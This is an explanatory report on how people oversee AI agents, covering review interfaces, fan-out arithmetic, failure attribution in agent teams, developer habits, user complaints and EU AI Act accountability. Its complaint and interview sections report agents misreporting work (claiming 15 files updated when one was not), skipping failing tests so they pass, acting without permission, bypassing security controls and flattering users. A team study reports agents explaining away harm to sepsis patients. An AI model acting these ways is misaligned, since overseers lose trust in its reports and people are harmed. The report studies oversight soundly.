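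People improved in the second half of the session, after they had seen how their first three solutions did. They fixed 18 of 35 hidden defects, compared with 10 of 36 in the first half. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but more of the checks they ran were relevant to the task. Practice may account for part of the gain, but the gain suggests that people can learn to choose more relevant checks.

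The same distinction applies to a browsing agent. Asking it whether it is sure about the museum tickets is a generic check, while comparing the booking date with the family's calendar could reveal a wrong day. In the third Magentic-UI study, people often checked the agent's arithmetic and missed an error elsewhere. Checking a sum does not reveal whether one of the prices in it was invented.

### What a review view has to show

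The missed errors in these studies suggest four things that a reviewer needs to see. For the aquarium question, they might look like this:

| | Example | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Two adults, children aged five and two, four visits | Confirm that the agent answered the right question |
| Assumptions | The family doesn't live in Washington; all visits are on weekdays | Correct a choice the agent made for them |
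| Evidence | The aquarium's ticket page with the chosen date selected | Compare each price with its source |
| What was not checked | Youth price not found, so estimated; no other dates opened | Decide whether to look further |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last interface already listed requirements, assumptions and evidence, and marked some requirements as unknown, yet people caught no more errors with it. The quality of these entries therefore matters a great deal, and it especially matters who decides that a requirement has been met.

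A tick based on the agent's own account adds nothing except confidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking every claim about an outcome to the action that verified it, and marking claims that have no such action. "All tests pass" would then carry a warning if no test had run. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a review tool that makes similar links between claims and the actions, files and checks that support them. (It is unrelated to the approval prompt of the same name.)

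The agent's list of assumptions should be prominent because the user's knowledge is most useful there. Participants in the second study praised the list, and two used it to find errors. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts while given various prompts to think harder. Those prompted to examine assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those prompted with "what if" questions missed the most. Participants in the third Magentic-UI study also wanted to change an assumption and have the agent update its work, which would make the list useful even when the agent has made no mistake.

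Showing people the source seems better than giving them more prose about it. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, written reasoning made people more likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, while highlighting the relevant text had no clear effect either way. Software that selects the evidence can miss some of it, so users still need access to the full trace. HANSEL's software found 86% of the pages that mattered, so it would sometimes leave out the page containing the error.

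Gaps in the agent's work are the hardest part to show. One participant in the second study preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had been unable to find. A participant in the third study could check individual facts but couldn't tell whether the search was complete. Software can automatically record some gaps, such as a list the agent never scrolled through or a requirement with no source, but it can't list a better website that the agent never found.

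A second model could also search the trace for anything that contradicts the answer and put that at the top. Wang and colleagues count such independent review among the controls that would have covered most of the failures they examined. For the pizza order, the second model would have compared the three items in the log with the two in the cart.

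## What changes when one person oversees many agents?

In the third Magentic-UI study, people who caught an error using the ordinary trace took about four and a half minutes to find it. Someone overseeing several agents has to spend that time repeatedly, while the other agents continue unobserved or sit idle.

A person may oversee agents working on separate tasks, such as booking museum tickets and sorting invoices. A mistake in the invoices can't affect the tickets, so the main difficulty is a shortage of time. But when agents hand work to each other, as they do in Magentic-UI, one agent's mistake can show up in another's work, and even an overseer with plenty of time may not know which agent to check.

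### How many separate tasks can one person handle?

Robotics researchers worked on the time problem before computer-use agents existed. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's independence by its neglect time, which is how long it can work usefully while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it going again. Together they give the fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can serve:

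fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If an agent works for 20 minutes unattended and then needs 4 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 20 ÷ 4 + 1, or six agents. The person spends 4 minutes on each agent in turn, and after 24 minutes the first one needs attention again.

This works only if the agents come back in perfect rotation. In practice two may ask at the same moment and then nobody asks for ten minutes. Suppose the working and attention times vary at random around the same averages (following exponential distributions, the usual textbook assumption). Queueing theory then gives these results:

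| Agents | Agents working at a given moment | Share of the person's time taken up | Average wait for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 47% | 1.5 min |
| 4 | 3.0 | 60% | 2.6 min |
| 6 | 4.0 | 81% | 5.7 min |
| 8 | 4.6 | 93% | 10.4 min |

With perfect timing, five of the six agents would be working at any moment, compared with four under random timing. Going from six agents to eight under random timing mostly adds waiting.

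Switching between tasks lowers the fan-out further. If the person needs two minutes to remember what each agent was doing, the interaction time rises to six minutes and the fan-out falls to 4.3. The loss probably grows with the number of agents, since the person has been away from each one for longer. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new model that takes more account of the human, and reports that it predicts better than the usual models based on neglect time.

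A worse defect for oversight is that the formula doesn't count missed errors. In Hossain and colleagues' approval experiment, people with the ledger approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as people with the short description. But for an agent that asks once every 20 minutes, the decision times give a fan-out of about 75 with the short description and only 37 with the ledger.

Neglect time is also easy to overestimate. *Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, instead uses activity time, which is how long a robot can act before it needs a new command. A robot, or an agent that never asks a question, may keep acting for longer than anyone should leave it alone.

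Twenty minutes was a long time for an agent to work independently in early 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude Code's median stretch of independent work was about 45 seconds, although one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes. The stretches have since lengthened. Anthropic says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro told Vorwerck that he usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when he needs to. He also left one agent running from 10 pm to 5 am and found three proposed code changes in the morning. An agent running overnight needs hardly any attention while it works, but the person overseeing it receives all of its work for review at once.

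### Waiting agents at Anthropic

Anthropic has measured the shortage of attention among its own staff. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 the agents that employees steered interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. They call human attention the bottleneck on the agents' output. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) that about 80% of the elapsed time in sessions was spent waiting for a person.

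*At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) calls the employees' response "meta-work", which includes building tools to watch their agents and monitoring the flow of work between them. Meta-work rose from 10% of the average employee's interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These figures are shares of sessions, so they don't show how much of their working time employees spend managing agents.

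The study also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the results by department:

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
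| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Reading everything would take 424 hours, and a week has only 168. An overseer needs to read only the steps that matter for checking the result, which were about a quarter of the steps in the web traces examined in HANSEL. At that rate, the reading would still take 106 hours a week, so most of what an engineer's agents write will go unread however conscientious the engineer is.

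The 80% figure is harder to interpret. It suggests that people, rather than model speed, limit how much gets done in these sessions. But leaving an agent waiting does its user little harm, and someone who opens more sessions than they can attend to always has one ready when they are free. Ten sessions that are each idle 80% of the time do as much work as two that run constantly. Hochstein points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

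A few very long gaps can also make up much of the total idle time. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington analysis of sessions with Claude and Codex, found that the median person replied in about 86 seconds. The average gap was nearly 40 minutes, because some people left sessions open overnight and one came back after 31 days. The longest 1% of gaps, all above about 11 hours, account for at least a sixth of the idle time. If Anthropic's 80% figure includes such gaps, part of it is time when people were asleep.

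Idle time also includes the time people spend checking carefully. A developer who reads a change for ten minutes before replying adds ten minutes of idle time, when approving it unread would have added a few seconds. A company could therefore reduce idle time fastest by getting its staff to check less.

Handing the supervision to an agent doesn't keep the models busy either. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which one Claude Code session managed the others, approving their plans and merging their finished work. The agents built 11 features of a phone app in 14.6 hours, and the model was working for 26% of that time. Much of the work was running tests and building the app, which take time whether a person or an agent supervises.

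### Which agent needs the person first?

An engineer at Anthropic compared the agents to children, one who wants a juice box opened and another who has cut a finger, whose requests are both "voiced with the same level of concern". Hochstein connects this to an older finding about automation, that a machine can't judge when to interrupt people unless it has a model of what they are doing. For example, an agent in one session has no information about whether another is about to pay for something.

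The software around the agents therefore has to do the sorting. At the least, it needs status indicators that show whether each agent is working, waiting for an answer, or finished. Fortin, writing for a company that sells an approval tool, recommends collecting every waiting question in one list, because a question in a forgotten browser tab holds up an agent until somebody finds it. He would also keep questions that block an agent separate from finished work, which people could read once or twice a day. If finished work piles up faster than anyone can read it, he advises starting nothing new until the pile shrinks.

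The order of the list also matters. A good list would show how much damage a wrong answer to each request could do and how much harm a delay could do. Suppose one agent wants to pay €90 for non-refundable tickets, and another asks which folder to put the invoices in. A list designed to keep agents busy would put the folder question first because it takes seconds to answer, while a list ranked by stakes would put the payment first. Neither order is quite right, because the payment can usually wait until the user has time to check the date, but it is urgent if the tickets may sell out. The software could judge the potential damage from the type of action, as Magentic-UI does, without relying on the agent's own sense of urgency.

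A list of agents' questions also omits errors the agents did not detect. Finished work therefore needs to be ranked for review too, with a payment summary for the accountant above a list of restaurants, even though neither agent has asked a question.

Making each question easy to answer helps more than reordering the list. Fortin estimates that a question takes ten minutes to answer if it sends the user to three different tabs, but ten seconds if it comes with two or three options and a recommendation. Saving that time would greatly increase the fan-out. But the recommendation comes from the agent, and a user who takes ten seconds will usually accept it. This is fine for a folder name, but if the question is about a payment, the ten minutes may have included the only independent check.

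Kin, the product Fortin describes, also groups requests when an app sends more than ten in a minute, so that the user can answer the rest at once. Refusing them all is a useful way to stop an app quickly in an emergency, but approving them all is risky unless they are nearly identical, and approval fatigue will make it tempting.

A user who comes back after an hour needs to know what has happened. Haldar, in *Human-Agent Interaction Is Becoming the Bottleneck*, already has a view of all his sessions but wants a paragraph or two at the top that explains what got done, with links to each session. He also complains that long agent chats have no bookmarks to the user's own messages. Those bookmarks would help with oversight because the user's last instruction is the natural starting point for a summary. The summary could list what has changed since then, what the agent has assumed, and which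 decisions are waiting. If the agent writes the summary alone, it will have the same gaps as the closing messages that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, and a user with six sessions is less likely to notice them.

These ideas come from developers and vendors, not from experiments. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* suggests that users may already have a cruder solution, focusing on one agent while the others idle or do simple tasks.

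### Why faults are harder to place in a team

When agents work on the same task, a better list of questions doesn't tell the user where a mistake began. Suppose a family wants to visit a museum on Sunday, when tickets cost €10 each, and a team of agents finds the price for four people:

| Step | Agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asks for Sunday's ticket price |
| 2 | Browsing agent | Opens the page for Saturday and reads €12 |
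| 3 | Browsing agent | Reports "€12 per person" |
| 4 | Coding agent | Multiplies by four and reports €48 |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Tells the user that Sunday's tickets cost €48 |

The coding agent and the orchestrator made no mistakes of their own, and the total in step 5 looks plausible. The word "Saturday" appeared on one screen in step 2 but in none of the messages.

Researchers call the search for the origin of such a fault "failure attribution". *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates the step at which a failure becomes visible from the decisive step, which is defined by a thought experiment. Correct one step, let the agents carry on from there, and see whether the task now succeeds. Several steps may pass this test, so researchers usually look for the earliest. In symbols, the decisive step is

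i* = min { i : Z(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0 }

where τ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the run with step *i* corrected, and *Z* is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. In the example, correcting step 2 or step 3 would rescue the answer, so the decisive step is 2.

A repair should start at the earliest mistake, but a safeguard may work better at another step. An orchestrator that always requested the date with the price would have caught this error and many others like it.

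Attribution is difficult even for people who have the full record. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) notes that the work is a heavy burden for human annotators, who often disagree. The labels used to evaluate any automated method are therefore somewhat uncertain.

### Can software find the faulty step?

The simplest automated method gives an AI model the whole record and asks it to name the agent and the step. Another shows the model one step at a time and asks after each whether the decisive mistake has happened yet. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the two usual scores. Step accuracy is how often the method names the exact step, and agent accuracy is how often it names the right agent. Naming the agent is easier because one agent may act dozens of times in a run.

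When the Who&When benchmark appeared in 2025, the best methods tested on it identified the agent at fault in 53.5% of cases and the step at fault in 14.2%. A tool with that step accuracy would send the user to the wrong step about six times out of seven. Knowing that the browsing agent was at fault doesn't narrow the search much, because that agent takes most of the steps in most tasks.

A later method, *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026), scores each step with a small program instead of relying on a large model's written reasoning. The paper reports higher step accuracy on Who&When than methods built on large models, in 79% less time than the fastest of them. According to *DCFA* (2026), existing methods get worse on long traces, which are the ones a person would most like help with. Several agents may be at fault in one run, and *ASCon* (2026) tries to identify each of them, along with its faulty steps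 and the kind of failure.

High scores on such a benchmark would still leave the user needing to notice that a run had failed. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes a set of 184 runs for testing attribution, produced by two multi-agent systems running on GPT-4o. Every run had failed, so the software is given the fact that something went wrong. The family with the €48 total has no reason to look for an error.

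### Going back and changing a message

The direct way to test a suspected step is to change it and rerun the task. AGDebugger, a research tool from 2025, lets a developer return a team of agents to an earlier message, edit it and continue from there. In the museum example, the developer would go back to step 3, add "this is Saturday's price" and see whether the orchestrator requests Sunday's price.

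A successful rerun after an edit may not mean the edit helped, because AI models don't behave identically each time. If a team of agents would get the task right in 40% of reruns without the edit, one success is weak evidence, while three in a row would happen by luck only about 6% of the time. But three reruns of a 40-minute task take two hours, so few users outside software development will do them.

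A rerun may also repeat actions the agents took in the outside world, such as emailing the total to the grandparents again. Such a tool is safest when run on a copy of the website or files, which developers often have but ordinary users don't.

### When every agent assumes that another has checked

The museum error had one clear origin, but a team can also fail when each agent does its own part acceptably and none takes responsibility for the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this without a human overseer. It compared one agent working alone with a team of nine running on the same model, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers.

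In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, for an average cost of at least $1,445 even if it treated nobody by mistake. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between them.

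Teams of agents made worse choices for patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A user therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone, or from how the team behaves on a different task.

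Srinivasan and colleagues had an AI model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Agents in teams that noticed the harm were also more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Each agent had been told to work on one part of the program and did so, which is what a user would normally want.

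The researchers then tried ways of closing the gap. The table gives the improvement over the ordinary team on the sepsis task, across all five models, and how much of it the testing, noticing and fixing account for statistically:

| Arrangement | Extra share of sepsis cases caught | Explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 74% |
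| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The lead's results varied by model. The project manager wrote the document, which set out the safety requirements, before dividing the work. It seems to have made the agents more cautious without getting them to test more. Using the lead and the document together worked most reliably. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. A large number of reviewers is therefore no reason for a user to feel reassured if each one looks at only one piece.

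The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. Testing, noticing and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap on the news task with only one of the five models. The study also deliberately set goals that could not all be met, so it measures which goal the agents sacrificed. A person might have wanted a different compromise from the single agent's.

A person told early on that the two targets conflicted could have raised the budget or accepted a lower target, and no agent had the authority to do either. But a person who read only the project manager's reports would have heard about eight finished parts, and would have had to ask whether anyone had run the whole program on real patients. The study doesn't show how often people would ask, or whether agents that expected a human to check would test even less.

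## What happens to oversight in everyday work?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or two, and a researcher decided what each person would check. At work, people decide that for themselves, often with a deadline, and they form habits over months. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers about these habits in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work.

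### Where developers put their effort

The developers did some work at each of the four moments of oversight, but very unevenly. They talked most about reviewing finished code. Before the agent started, many also drafted a plan with it and split a large job into pieces small enough to test separately. One wrote the crucial lines of code by hand when the agent's plan kept missing the point. Habits varied more in setting limits in advance. Some developers kept lists of things the agent must never delete, while others left the default settings unchanged.

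Most developers never read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and the few who did only skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the tasks were small, so the agent finished quickly and the developer could look at the result. Developers noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. They saw little point in steering a run that had gone wrong. One found that a redirected agent didn't get back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

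How carefully people reviewed the code depended on its purpose. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Careful review is also repetitive. An agent that fixes one problem may change something else, so the reviewer has to read everything again after each fix. If a change takes 20 minutes to read and needs three rounds of fixes, the reviewer spends 80 minutes reading.

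To save time, the developers used four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as a necessary response to having too much to read, not as laziness. The interviews couldn't show how many errors the developers missed, but users' complaints give a good idea of which errors these shortcuts would miss.

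### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They were looking for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect, so they left out complaints that an agent simply wasn't capable enough. They built a first set of categories from 120 posts, used an AI model to search for categories they had missed, and then had the model label the whole collection. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories and seven groups:

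| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Instructions and plans | 26.8% | It departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | It reports an action it never took |
| Limits of its authority | 15.7% | It does something consequential without asking |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | It gives way to the user against the evidence |
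| Exposing information | 2.5% | It reveals customers' names |
| Gaming the task | 1.9% | It passes a check without meeting the check's purpose |

With their shortcuts, developers would miss several of these failures. A reviewer who reads only the plan won't see departures from the expected course of work, which made up 11.5% of the total. Passing tests prove little if the agent has tampered with them. When one user asked an agent to fix failing tests, it marked them to be skipped. Skimming an agent's summary doesn't help if the summary is false. One agent reported that it had updated all 15 files when it had left one unchanged, and the user learned this only later.

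The last shortcut, trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects, is the hardest to avoid. One developer in the interviews had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they couldn't judge Go. Another felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers. That is reasonable if the agents make unrelated mistakes. In that case, if each is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. But if they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 80%.

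The Reddit percentages don't measure how common each failure is, because people post about whatever surprised or annoyed them. Mittal and colleagues therefore surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each read short scenarios illustrating five of the failure categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them. The failures that the most respondents had experienced were not the ones that came up most on Reddit, and the two rankings were essentially unrelated. Unprompted recall was also a poor measure, since only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure when asked before seeing any scenarios.

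People surveyed expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories), which is the survey's most worrying result for oversight. They rated bypassing a security control among the most serious failures, and 5 of the 17 people asked about it had experienced it. By comparison, 13 of 16 had experienced flattery, which is visible in the agent's replies. People can report only the failures they notice, so the survey probably undercounts hidden ones.

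### An interface built around the user's terms

Mittal and colleagues blame part of the problem on traces that list actions in order, because users must then work out whether each action fits their request. They propose organising the interface around the user's "mandate", meaning their expectations about how the agent should do the task.

For the museum errand, the mandate might be four tickets for Sunday, no resale sites and no more than €60. Before starting, the agent could show how it understood these terms and rehearse the whole job without buying anything. During the job, the interface would group actions by goal and alert the user when the terms were about to change, for example if a booking fee pushed the total to €64. Afterwards, the interface would show screenshots or a short replay recorded by the software, so the user wouldn't have to rely on the agent's report.

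The researchers haven't built or tested this proposal. An alert about changed terms would suit someone who has stopped watching, but the software has to recognise the change, which is easy when a price changes and hard when the change conflicts with an expectation the user never stated. Organising the evidence by requirement didn't help people catch more errors in the last Magentic-UI study, so using the software's own recordings is the more promising part of the proposal.

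### Do experienced users check less, or check differently?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses Claude Code records to compare thousands of users with different amounts of experience, a scale that interviews and complaints don't cover. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops).

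Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with newcomers checking each action in advance and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder plays down the change, saying experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but about 91% of turns still ran uninterrupted.

Some of the increase would have happened even if nobody had become more attentive. A person who gets a prompt before every action can object by refusing it, but once the prompts are off, they can only object during the work by interrupting. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. And people who disliked working this way may have given up before their 750th session.

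The reasons for interrupting are more informative than the rate. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common, at 32%, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical context. In another 17%, users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone. Stopping a dangerous action wasn't among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented one.

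If people had only become complacent, they would probably have interrupted less often, so the figures fit a change of method better. But the interruption rate, like the approval rate, doesn't measure what share of harmful actions people stopped, so it can't show that the new method is safer.

Experienced users also rely more on the agent to decide when to involve them. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent can detect its own uncertainty. But in agents that Anthropic's customers built themselves, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high because Claude sometimes identified a human who wasn't there.

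All of this predates August 2026, when Anthropic made automated review the default for many users. Newcomers used to start by approving actions one at a time, which may have taught them what the agent tends to get wrong. Many now start in a mode much closer to the one people used to choose after hundreds of sessions. It is an open question whether they will learn when to interrupt without that early practice.

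### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that current agents damage the abilities people need to oversee them.

One argument is that the user wants the job finished but is also supposed to look for reasons to stop it. Approval fatigue sets in, and lack of practice makes the user a worse judge of the work, so the user relies more on the agent's own account of it.

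The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Companies may use people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well and train later versions on them. Suppose one version of an agent mentions a doubt about a price and another leaves it out. If tired users approve the second version more often, training will favour leaving doubts out, and the next users will have even less information for judging the agent's work. This risk is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened.

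The evidence is much stronger for some parts of the argument than for others. Work with agents provides direct evidence that people tire during a session, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. Rest should reverse much of that effect. The developer interviews also support the idea that people understand work less well when an agent does it. One developer spent a long time trying to change a font size because the agent had written the code. This suggests that the developer no longer understood that program, but not that they had lost the ability to program.

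The claim that people lose skill over months or years is mostly an inference from other technology. The paper draws on Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants and on studies of other automated tools and chatbots, including one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used the software. This shows that a tool can distract or mislead an expert immediately, but it isn't evidence of lost skill, because the same readers did better without the tool.

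A direct test would measure how well developers find errors unaided, have half of them work with agents for six months, and then measure everyone again. The test is worth the effort because developers already spend a lot of time with agents. Anthropic puts the average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. Other people may never learn to find errors unaided, like the developer who shipped code in Go, and a before-and-after test of experienced staff would miss them.

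### Remedies and what they cost

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose changes both to the software and to how employers organise the work. For an accountant whose agents reconcile invoices, some of them might look like this:

| Remedy | In practice | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to a view first | Write down the expected total before seeing the agent's | Slower decisions |
| Review in batches | Check a morning's related invoices together | Too late for payments already made |
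| Practise without the agent | Do one reconciliation in ten by hand | Some of the time saved by the agent |
| Breaks, rotation and shifts | Hand over to a colleague after a fixed period | More trained staff |
| Separate the roles | Choose an overseer who gains nothing from approving | Impossible for someone booking their own tickets |
| Monitor the overseer | See whether they ask for more evidence when the stakes rise | Surveillance at work |

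*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges the surveillance problem and warns that people may learn to satisfy whatever the employer measures. It also cites early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce overreliance. That makes organisational remedies such as breaks and rotation more attractive, because they don't require people to notice that they are tired. Practising without the agent also gives the accountant work done by hand to compare with the agent's results.

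The paper rejects the claim that people will simply adapt to agents as they did to search engines. People evaluate the results a search engine returns, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but not to expect it to fail.

### Could people make fewer, larger decisions?

A more serious reply is that people don't need to follow every step if they keep control of the decisions that matter. Anthropic makes a similar argument and advises governments not to require human approval of every action. In its sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, so a person might have enough time to check each irreversible action properly.

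*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* gives the example of a research leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. She can't approve every reply, and looking only at overall patterns would miss individual breaches of confidence, so she sets rules and priorities and specifies when the agent must pass a message to her. She might want to see everything from journalists, for instance. Later she reads the log and revises the rules.

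This kind of oversight relies on people making the larger decisions themselves. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes that as the usual assumption about experts who hand work to an agent. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested it in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 professional analysts, who used an AI coding agent to study some data and then recommend a policy. Before the final recommendation, the analysts had to make four choices about the analysis, each between two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip that the analysts didn't know about determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

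Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical choices, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the policy, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

Both options were defensible, so the analysts weren't making mistakes by agreeing, and the trial doesn't show that they would have accepted a harmful suggestion. But the result is a problem for anyone who plans to leave the analysis to an agent and keep only the final decision, because the agent's earlier choices may have largely settled that decision before the analyst makes it.

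The analysts' accounts would not have revealed this. More than half considered the recommendation more theirs than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent. An employer therefore can't find out whether an expert judged independently just by asking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend having the expert write down a preferred method before the agent suggests one, which would at least make any change of mind visible.

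### Who answers for the agent's mistakes?

An expert who signs a recommendation that an agent largely shaped is usually still responsible for it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The design must let overseers understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also help them stay aware that they may rely on the system too much.

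The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its use. The listed uses include recruitment, credit scoring and access to education, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products also counts as high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, unlike one that buys museum tickets. As adopted in 2024, the Act's high-risk rules were to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to the regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

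Article 14 requires a system that people *can* oversee, and it is easier to show that they can than that they do it well. A stop button and a training course may look good in an audit even if the overseer approves nearly everything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* criticizes such rules for barely addressing whether anyone can realistically meet the demands at each decision.

That gap leads to the objection that a nominal overseer takes the blame without control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. Suppose an employer has one clerk approve 300 payments a day and an agent sends €5,000 to the wrong supplier. The record will show that the clerk clicked "approve", but not that the clerk had about a minute and a half for each payment. Article 26 of the Act offers some protection by requiring organisations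 that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* separates having to answer for an outcome from being at fault. The person who set the agent's rules owes others an explanation even if they did nothing wrong, because they had the chance to take precautions. The explanation should identify whether the rules were badly chosen, the software translated them badly, the agent broke them, or nobody inspected the results. Summer Yue gave her email agent a clear limit, so the main failure was in how the software kept and enforced it.

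This account is fair to people who set the rules, but many employees don't set them. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that another team had installed the agent and probably chosen the model too. An employee in that position can reasonably answer for how carefully they reviewed the code, but the people who chose the agent, set its permissions and decided how much time to allow for review should explain those decisions.
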